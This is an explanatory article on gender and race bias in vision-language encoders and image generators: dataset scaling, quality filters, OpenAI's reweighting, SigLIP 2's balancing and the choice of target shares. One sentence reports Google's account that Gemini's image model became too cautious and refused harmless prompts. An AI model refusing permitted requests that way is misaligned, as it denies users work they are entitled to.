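Balancing data and editing pictures take a lot of work, which developers could skip if biases faded as datasets grew. Two Google DeepMind papers from February 2025 are relevant here. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on up to 100 billion different image-text pairs without balancing them. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) applied the balancing method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues to the training data of a family of encoders that other developers can build into their own systems.

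### The same mix at three sizes

Wang and colleagues collected WebLI-100B, a set of 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. They drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs, and trained SigLIP models of three sizes (B, L and H, from smallest to largest) on all three sets. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, so those using the 1-billion-pair set went through it 100 times.

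To measure representation bias, the researchers counted how often a model preferred the label "Male" to "Female" for a random ImageNet picture.

| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| L | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| H | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

A hundred times more data made the default slightly weaker in one model, slightly stronger in another and left the third almost unchanged.

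This is unsurprising because a random 1% of a dataset has almost exactly the same group shares as the whole. In a sample of a billion pairs, a group's share would typically differ from its share in the full dataset by less than 0.002 percentage points. Associations also stay the same, except for labels so rare that the sample has only a few hundred examples.

More data helps with rare subjects because it includes more examples of them. About 0.04% of the pages are in Telugu, an Indian language, so the smallest set has roughly 360,000 Telugu pairs and the largest has 36 million. The H model found the right Telugu caption for a picture 3.6% of the time when trained on the smallest set and 34.7% when trained on the largest. Pictures of men and women are common in all three sets, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the male default.

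To measure association bias, the researchers showed the models FairFace portraits and had them choose between two occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". They compared the choices for men and women across five such pairs and found no reduction in bias with more data. The paper shows these results only in charts, so small changes are hard to judge.

### Error gaps between regions and incomes

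Wang and colleagues also measured how error rates differ between groups, and they conclude that more data helps with this problem. They used Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes, and GeoDE, which contains photographs of objects from six world regions. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

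| Test | Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, by income | B | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| | L | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| | H | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| GeoDE, by region | B | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| | L | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| | H | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The conclusion holds for regions, where the gap was smallest with 100 billion pairs for all three models. For incomes, it holds only for the B model, because the gap grew slightly for L and barely changed for H.

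Some of these changes may be noise. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained each of their SigLIP models three times, and the margin of error for overall accuracy on Dollar Street was about half a point. The difference in accuracy between two income groups should vary more than that.

The gap between regions can also shrink when accuracy falls for both. Between 1 billion and 100 billion pairs, the B model's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.8% on African pictures and from 94.1% to 93.3% on European ones, so the gap shrank because accuracy fell more on the European pictures. The L model's gap shrank because its accuracy rose for both regions, and rose more for Africa.

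Changing the mix of data affected the income gap more than adding data did. Pouget and colleagues trained one B-sized model on the English part of WebLI and another on pairs in all languages, with the captions translated into English. The income gap was 32.5 points for the first and 27.4 for the second. But the English-only model was about two points more accurate on ImageNet, so a developer who looks only at ImageNet will choose the data that works worse for poor households. Pouget and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by training on worldwide data first and finishing with a short round on English data.

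### When a larger dataset has a different mix

LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, is about five times as large as LAION-400M. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models trained on the two datasets. The test images were 597 portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. For each portrait, the models chose among eight labels taken or adapted from the original CLIP paper: "human being", "animal", three species of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

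In the largest model, ViT-L/14, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 12.4% with LAION-400M to 77.4% with LAION-2B. For Latino men, it rose from 1.9% to 71.2%. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 65% and 69%, but they are percentage points. The share fell in two smaller models.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the choice of labels. Only one of the eight labels, "a photo of a human being", is neutral, and few people would caption a portrait that way. Birhane and colleagues warn that a synonym or a different sentence template could reverse the results. The difference between groups is more informative, because the labels are the same for every portrait.

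| Model | Dataset | Black men labelled "criminal" | White men labelled "criminal" | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 99.5% | 89.2% | 10.2 |
| | LAION-2B | 79.6% | 33.3% | 46.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 89.0% | 62.6% | 26.4 |
| | LAION-2B | 49.5% | 26.9% | 22.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 12.4% | 8.1% | 4.3 |
| | LAION-2B | 77.4% | 61.3% | 16.1 |

The gap between Black and White men is an association bias, and it grew in two of the three models. One of these, ViT-B/32, counts as an improvement if we look only at how often it used the label, which fell for both groups. The gap grew because the label became much rarer for White men than for Black men. Another chart in the paper implies that the ViT-B/32 gap widened by only 14 points, perhaps because the chart averages several versions of the model. The small decrease in the ViT-B/16 gap could easily be chance.

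These results do not contradict those from WebLI-100B, because LAION-400M is not a random sample of LAION-2B. Both datasets contain only pairs whose image and text CLIP rated as similar enough, but the threshold was 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B. Earlier work that Girrbach and colleagues review found more hateful content in LAION-2B, and about twice the gender skew in models trained on it. The LAION-2B ViT-L/14 model was also trained on about 32 billion examples, compared with about 13 billion for the LAION-400M model, and longer training on unbalanced data had raised association bias in the CLIP experiments. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of dataset size from the effects of content and training time.

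### Who a quality filter removes

The CLIP threshold used for LAION is a quality filter meant to discard pairs whose text does not describe the image. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined how such a filter affects the mix of people in a dataset. They applied one to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the unfiltered data of the DataComp research benchmark, and kept the 30% with the highest image-text similarity.

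They then ran Amazon's face analysis software on a sample and looked at about 11,000 images with a single face. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Men's share rose from 58.7% to 62.1%, and the representation bias, measured against a target of one half, rose from 0.087 to 0.121. A second labelling method gave a smaller increase in men's share, from 55.7% to 58.2%.

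The effect varied with age. Images of girls and young women passed the filter more often than images of boys and young men, while images of older women passed less often than images of older men. In each case, the filter favoured the group that was already more common. This pattern did not hold for race. White people made up about two thirds of the faces, but images of Black and Latino people passed more often than images of White people. Images of Asian people passed least often.

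Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Captions in most non-Western languages also passed less often, partly because CLIP learned mainly from English text. Hong and colleagues point out that some groups' pictures may come more often from websites with careful alt-text, so the filter may not be reacting to the groups themselves.

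The filter can also change associations. Texts with words such as "technology" and "career" passed more often when they mentioned men, and texts with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women. Suppose "technology" appears in 10% of the captions about men and 10% of those about women. If the filter keeps 40% of the technology captions about men, 30% of those about women and 30% of all other captions, the word appears in 12.9% of the remaining captions about men and 10% of those about women, an association that the original data did not have.

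Wang and colleagues tested how filtering training data affects a model. They made three sets of 5 billion pairs from WebLI-100B: a random sample of the English pairs, English pairs chosen by CLIP, and pairs chosen by a classifier they had trained on the raw multilingual data to recognise matching pairs. The table shows the results for L models after 30 billion examples. The middle column gives the accuracy at guessing where a Dollar Street photograph was taken, after a few examples from each place.

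| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Location accuracy | Representation bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 75.7% | 27.5% | 31.0 |
| CLIP filter | 76.1% | 17.2% | 14.1 |
| Trained classifier | 73.6% | 12.2% | 35.5 |

Both filters made the models much worse at recognising places, which Wang and colleagues take as a loss of cultural diversity. But the CLIP filter more than halved the male default, while the other filter strengthened it. The CLIP filter's score varied between 11 and 27 points during training, so its exact size means little. Still, at all five measurements, the CLIP filter's score was below the random sample's and the other filter's score was above it.

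This is surprising because the CommonPool audit found that the same kind of filter increased the surplus of men. The datasets differ, and Wang and colleagues did not count the men and women in theirs, so the surplus may not have grown there. Alternatively, the model's default may depend more on which objects appear with gendered words than on the surplus. CLIP probably gives a low score to a picture of a watch whose caption mentions a man, because no man is visible. Removing such pairs would weaken the link between objects and men even if more of the remaining people were men. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit the CLIP experiments, in which balancing objects reduced the default without changing the target shares of women and men.

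The CLIP filter also reduced the income gap on Dollar Street from 32.7 to 30.1 points, because it made the model worse for every income group and most of all for the richest.

### What changed in SigLIP 2

SigLIP 2 is a family of openly available encoders in four sizes, from 86 million to 1 billion parameters. It has the same architecture as SigLIP, so developers can replace SigLIP with SigLIP 2. Tschannen and colleagues trained it on WebLI's 10 billion images, with 90% of the image-text pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages. They used the filters from *CLIP the Bias* to reduce representation bias, such as uneven gender shares, and association bias, such as associations between gender and occupation. They do not report the target shares, the tolerances or the amount of data removed.

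The best-known result is for the L/16 model, which has 303 million parameters and divides each picture into patches 16 pixels wide. Its representation bias fell from 35.5% in the original SigLIP to 7.3% in SigLIP 2. These scores measure the distance from an even split. The original SigLIP associated 85.5% of random pictures with "men" rather than "women", which is 35.5 points above 50%. SigLIP 2 associates 57.3% with one gender, presumably still men, although the paper does not specify which.

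Like one-word answers, the score reflects only which options were chosen, not how strong each preference was, so the underlying probabilities may have changed by a different proportion.

Results for the other sizes are in the appendix.

| Model | Picture width (pixels) | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 256 | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| L/16 | 256 | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| So400m/14 | 224 | 33.3 | 7.4 |
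| So400m/14 | 384 | 33.9 | 7.5 |
| So400m/16 | 256 | 37.3 (multilingual version) | 7.2 |
| g/16 | 256 | no such model | 7.9 |

The B/16 models kept about half of their bias. Tschannen and colleagues attribute this to size, noting that larger models tend to be less biased. But size made almost no difference in the original SigLIP or in the models trained on WebLI-100B. The smallest SigLIP 2 models also went through an extra stage of training on 4 billion examples, selected by another model that had been fine-tuned on a separate high-quality dataset. If that selection favoured pictures and captions that link objects with men, it could have undone part of the balancing. The CLIP experiments showed that the last part of training strongly affects the default. Testing the B models before and after the extra stage would show whether size or the selection is responsible.

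### How much credit the filters deserve

SigLIP 2 differs from SigLIP in more than its filters. During training, a decoder also learned to write captions and locate objects from the image encoder's output. For the last 20% of training, the encoder also learned to match its representation of part of an image to its representation of the whole, and to fill in hidden patches. The mix of languages changed too. Tschannen and colleagues did not train a version of SigLIP 2 without the filters, so their results can't show how much each change contributed.

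Adding languages is unlikely to be the main cause. The multilingual version of the original SigLIP scored 37.3, the highest in the comparison. In WebLI-100B, raising the share of seven rare languages from less than 1% to 7% of the data lowered the L models' scores by about three points. The captioning and hidden-patch tasks are harder to rule out, since neither paper tests their effect on bias.

The balancing filters are still the most likely cause of most of the fall. In the CLIP experiments, where little besides the data changed, balancing moved the same kind of default in the same direction. Some caution is needed, though, because the CLIP quality filter also halved this score, and it wasn't designed to balance gender.

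The paper gives no score for association bias in the main text or appendix, although the filters also targeted it. The large fall in representation bias is weak evidence that association bias fell too. In the earlier SigLIP run, balancing reduced the largest occupation gap by only 12 to 28%. SigLIP 2 could match pictures of objects almost equally with men and women and still link nurses strongly with women. Because the models are public, other researchers can run the occupation test on them.

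Tschannen and colleagues do report the income gap on Dollar Street. In all eight comparisons, the gap was smaller in SigLIP 2 than in the matching SigLIP model, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points. They describe the benefit as very minor or absent. The gender filters did not target income, so there was little reason to expect a larger reduction.

An occupation test would matter because many systems may inherit SigLIP 2's associations. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) combines image encoders with language models and scores them on tasks such as answering questions about pictures. SigLIP 2 encoders took the top nine places, but the ranking measures quality, not gender bias.

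The language model in such a system can also add biases. Marin-Llobet and colleagues studied the four vision-language models that had labelled most hairdressers male, none of which uses SigLIP 2. At each layer, they compared the vectors for parts of the picture with those for gendered words. Associations with women peaked in the middle layers and weakened before the output, while associations with men grew stronger. For babysitters, the models' internal associations could lean towards women even though their answers were mostly "male". A more balanced encoder may therefore not make the answers balanced, so tests need to cover the complete system as well.

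## Text-to-image generators: filters, prompts and the choice of target

A text-to-image generator has to fill in details that the user left out. For example, the prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify a gender, but the picture will usually show one. Generators learn from the same kind of captioned web images as CLIP, so how often each group appears in the data and what it is associated with can both affect the pictures. Developers have tried to correct the results by changing the training data and the way the finished product handles prompts, but they disagree about what a correct result would be.

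### A filter that removed more pictures of women

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022, describes how the company prepared hundreds of millions of captioned images for its generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images and set them to miss as few as possible, which caused many false alarms. The filtering removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break any rules.

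OpenAI tested how filtering affected a generator by training two versions of another model, GLIDE, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. Filtering also lowered the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

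These two reductions look too small to explain the CEO pictures. If women had been 30% of the CEOs in the data, cuts of 14% and 6% would have left them at 28%. Either the filter removed female CEOs far more often than other women, or the generator exaggerated a small change. OpenAI gives no counts that would show which happened.

It explains its remedy with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats are then two thirds of what remains, and counting every dog twice in the training loss restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI did not have to name any categories. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to guess which dataset an image came from, and gave each remaining image x the weight

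w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Because the classifier was trained on equal numbers of images from both datasets, the weight also equals p_u(x)/p_f(x), where p_u and p_f are the frequencies of such images in the unfiltered and filtered data. The weight is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 for dogs and (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75 for cats, again a ratio of two to one.

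Ideal weights restore more than the group shares. For any quantity f that depends on the image,

Σ p_f(x) w(x) f(x) = Σ p_u(x) f(x)

provided the filter has not removed every image of some kind. If f is s, which marks the group, the formula restores the group's original share. If f is s·y, it restores how often group and label occur together. Suppose a filter removed 14% of the women and 6% of the men from the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs. The ideal weights would bring back the equivalent of 700 men and 300 women, of whom 40% and 10% are engineers. The representation bias would return to 0.20 and the association bias to 0.30. M4 moves the data towards chosen shares, whereas this method has the original web data as its target. OpenAI was open about this and called fixing the original biases a separate, harder problem.

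The method also works only if the classifier is imperfect. If the classifier learned the filter's exact rule, every image that passed would get the same weight, and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad kinds of pictures but not predict exactly which ones the filter would remove.

After reweighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1% more frequent. Using the weights to fine-tune the generator trained on filtered data also brought its images closer to those of the generator trained on unfiltered data. The published counts cover only single words, so they do not show whether pairs such as "woman" and "ceo" returned to their original frequency.

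According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company also changed its filters for the next version, loosening the broad ones for sexual and violent images and adding narrower ones, partly to filter out fewer pictures of women.

### Captions that mention gender

The LAION-400M audit showed that gender associations in captioned data predict those in Stable Diffusion's pictures, but a correlation cannot show whether the generator amplifies them. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the two directly. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training images whose captions mention it. They then generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used CLIP to label perceived gender. Their measure for an occupation is

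amplification = |women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

with both shares in percent. At first, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points on average. The number shrank as the researchers made the captions and prompts more alike.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
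| Only captions without gender information | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender information | 4.35 |
| The random captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore disappears when the captions resemble the prompts. One reason is that people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in the data are women. The pictures whose captions leave gender out would then show about 6 women and 56 men, so about 10% would be women. A generator that draws women for 10% of the prompts for "a mechanic" would match those pictures, but compared with the full data it would seem to have halved women's share.

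Captions and prompts also differ in what they refer to. In the training data, "president" can mean the head of a company or a charity, while the generator usually drew a head of state. Small changes in prompt wording had large effects. Women made up 9% of the pictures generated for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65% for "A photo of an attorney at work".

The 0.68 in the last row makes the generator look more faithful than it is. About 60% of the captions contain gender information, and the generator followed it 98% of the time, so the captions themselves account for most of the agreement. For captions without such information, amplification was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations that were mostly female in the data and mostly male in the pictures, or the reverse. A general tendency to depict men would produce such cases, so the averages may miss part of the generator's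 representation bias. The researchers also could not separate the influence of the CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts.

None of this helps a user who types "engineer" and gets mostly men, but it does change what a developer should correct. Suppose a dataset has 100 female and 100 male mechanics. At the rates above, 32 of the women and 70 of the men would have captions that leave gender out. A generator that learned from those 102 captions would draw women only 31% of the time. M4 could prevent this because it balances gender separately in images and captions. If an occupation has as many pictures of women as of men, and as many captions that mention women as men, the pictures whose captions leave gender out are also evenly split. Seshadri and colleagues also suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

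### The same mix for every prompt

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (2022) announced a technique for prompts, such as "firefighter", that describe a person without giving race or gender. The technique was meant to make the pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population, whereas OpenAI's reweighting had used the unfiltered web data as its target. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

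ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3. Images from an early trial had shown mostly white, young and female people, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to add more varied descriptions of people. Early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that should have had none.

Google's Gemini app had a more public failure in February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to draw white people. Within three weeks of launching the feature, Google stopped the app from generating people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity.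 But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". According to Raghavan, the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

This was tuning rather than a change to the training data, so the incident is not evidence that balancing a dataset produces such pictures. Raghavan does not explain whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model or both.

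A rule that requires the same mix of people for every prompt removes every association between a prompt's subject and the people shown, including the historically accurate one between the German army of the 1940s and white men. A rule that addressed only representation bias, by setting each group's overall share of the pictures, could leave that association in place, because other pictures could make up the difference.

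OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains figures that help distinguish representation bias from association bias. For prompts such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", 79% of the people GPT-4o's image generator drew were men, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3. If every prompt had produced a man 79% of the time, about 99% of prompts would have produced both genders at least once in 20 attempts, but only 46% did. Gender therefore depended strongly on the prompt as well as on a general lean towards men.

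A generator's measured representation bias depends on the prompts in the test, just as CLIP's depends on the test images. The early trial, in which most people in the images were female, used whatever prompts its users chose and took place before OpenAI tuned the prompt rewriting, so its result does not necessarily contradict the 86% for DALL·E 3.

OpenAI has not published comparable figures for its 2026 generators. Neither the *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) includes a test of which groups appear in the pictures.

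### Equal numbers, different surroundings

An even split between men and women can hide strong associations between gender and context. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) notes that most tests use occupations and so mainly find occupational bias. It describes an automatic search for other prompts that push a generator towards one gender. For prompts that put a person in some context, ordinary wording produced 35% men and 35% women. Prompts from the search produced 80% men and 10% women when it targeted men, and 31% men and 69% women when it targeted women.

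In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five generators 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and contexts, rather than searching for extreme cases. In the almost 2.3 million pictures they analysed, women appeared mostly in scenes of care and human contact, and men in scenes of technical or physical work.

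Associations can appear even in pictures without people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five generators for eight kinds of object, with prompts such as "car for women, one product only, no people". They made 20 pictures per demographic group for each object and generator, so every group had an equal share of the pictures by design. A vision-language model then recorded attributes such as colour and shape.

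They compared groups using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if an attribute has the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The divergence between men and women was 1 for the body type of cars, which were mostly sedans for men and compacts or hatchbacks for women. It was 0.62 for the style of the room around a sofa. One generator, Flux, made all 20 laptops for women rose gold.

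Choi and colleagues report that all 20 pictures shared an attribute value in 852 cases, or 26.6%. That percentage is consistent with a total of 3,200 cases, which counts each of eight attributes separately and includes prompts that mention no group. The rate of stereotyped results is probably lower, because some attributes concern whether an object or its background has text on it, and 20 pictures of toasters without text do not show a stereotype.

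A stronger objection is that the prompts ask for a product for a particular group, so a difference may be a reasonable response. Choi and colleagues accept that preferences differ between groups and object to exaggerating those differences, but they did not measure the preferences. Their prompts that name no group avoid this problem. The objects generated from those prompts resembled objects for middle-aged and white people more than objects for elderly people or women, which suggests that the generators default to certain groups even when no person is visible.

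Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts for cars and sofas reduced the divergence between groups by 31% on average. The pictures within each group became more varied with Flux but more alike with GPT Image-1, where cars for men and cars for women converged on a single design. A set of 40 identical cars would have an association bias of zero, because zero bias only requires the groups to get the same mix.

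Tests of debiasing methods often leave out the surroundings shown in an image. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) change the vector that represents the prompt, without retraining. For "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes versions that specify a male or a female doctor. The difference between the average vectors of the male and female versions gives a gender direction, and a formula determines how far to shrink the prompt's vector along it.

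The test used Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 34 occupations and 100 pictures for each. With two genders, the score is √2 × |women's share − ½|, averaged over occupations. It fell from 0.479 to 0.397, which corresponds to a typical split going from 84/16 to 78/22.

This score combines both biases. A generator that drew 84% men for every occupation would have only a representation bias, and one that drew 84% men for half of the occupations and 84% women for the other half would have only an association bias, yet both would score about 0.48. A score of zero would rule out both biases for these occupations, but a drop that stops short of zero does not show which bias fell. The score also doesn't measure what else is in the picture, so a generator could draw equal numbers of male and female doctors and still put only the men in operating theatres.

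Lian and colleagues also checked whether the generator still followed prompts that specify a gender. On five difficult prompts, 74.6% of the pictures had the right gender after the correction, compared with 75.4% before it. For three other methods, the figure was 53 to 67%. However, an automatic score for how well pictures match prompts fell from 32.8 to 24.2 after the correction.

### Which shares to aim for

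Lian and colleagues' score has a built-in target of equal shares for each group. The principle of indifference supports this target for prompts that don't mention gender. Equal shares also avoid repeating the message that a job belongs to one group. But they will mislead a reader who takes the pictures as a guide to who does a job today. For race/ethnicity, each group's share also depends on how many groups the developer distinguishes.

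Population shares offer a factual basis for the target, and for gender they are close to equal, but developers must still choose which population to use. OpenAI chose the world's in 2022. A year later, it conceded that its mix for DALL·E 3 might not match any specific culture or region. By 2025, its eventual goal was to fit the results to each user's location. That would make pictures more familiar to users, but it could produce the wrong mix for someone in Oslo illustrating a story set in Lagos.

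A third option is to match the workforce. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* cites a 2023 Bloomberg analysis in which women were 7% of the doctors drawn by Stable Diffusion, although they are 39% of doctors in the United States. A workforce target would correct this exaggeration but preserve the associations that exist in the workforce, including any that result from past discrimination. For example, 92% of the hairdressers would be women. The overall share of women would depend on what users request. If half of the requests were for doctors and half for hairdressers, about 66% of the people would be women. A workforce target can't be applied to prompts that name no occupation, such as "a happy person".

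Some people would prefer no correction, because users can specify whom they want to see and a company then does not have to decide how society should look. This is a fair objection to hidden changes to prompts, especially when they override what the user meant. But an uncorrected generator is not a neutral record of the web, because someone still has to choose the filters and captions. OpenAI's filters removed more women than men, and because captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual, short prompts produce fewer women than the training data contains.

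Choosing a measure can also implicitly set a target. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its data did not suggest a single correct balance, but it planned to track progress on gender with Shannon entropy, which is highest when the two genders have equal shares.

### Which associations to keep

The link between "mother" and women follows from the word's meaning, and few people would want to break it. A request for a particular person or event also has a factual answer, and a user who specifies a gender or race has already decided whom the image should show. OpenAI tests some of these cases with prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which it expects no variation. GPT-4o's generator matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. OpenAI wants the model to draw historically inaccurate images when users ask for them.

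Harder prompts, such as one for doctors in a 1950 hospital, have no uniform answer. Such a hospital had some female doctors, but fewer than a hospital today. Showing equal numbers of men and women would misrepresent the period, and showing only men would leave out the women who worked there. OpenAI's test covers only prompts for which OpenAI considers the answer uniform, so a high score does not show that a generator handles prompts like this one well. Present-day nurses and hairdressers are in fact mostly women, and the disagreement is about whether a picture should reflect that.

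Data balancing can allow exceptions. M4 corrects only the labels on its list, so a developer can exempt "mother" by leaving it off. If "soldier" is on the list but the period is not, M4 gives pictures of male soldiers from the 1940s the same lower weight as other pictures of male soldiers with the same labels. Fewer of the 1940s pictures remain, but if the wartime photographs showed only men before, they still do. A generator trained on this data could in principle draw women among today's soldiers and still draw men for a wartime army, though Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test M4 on generators.
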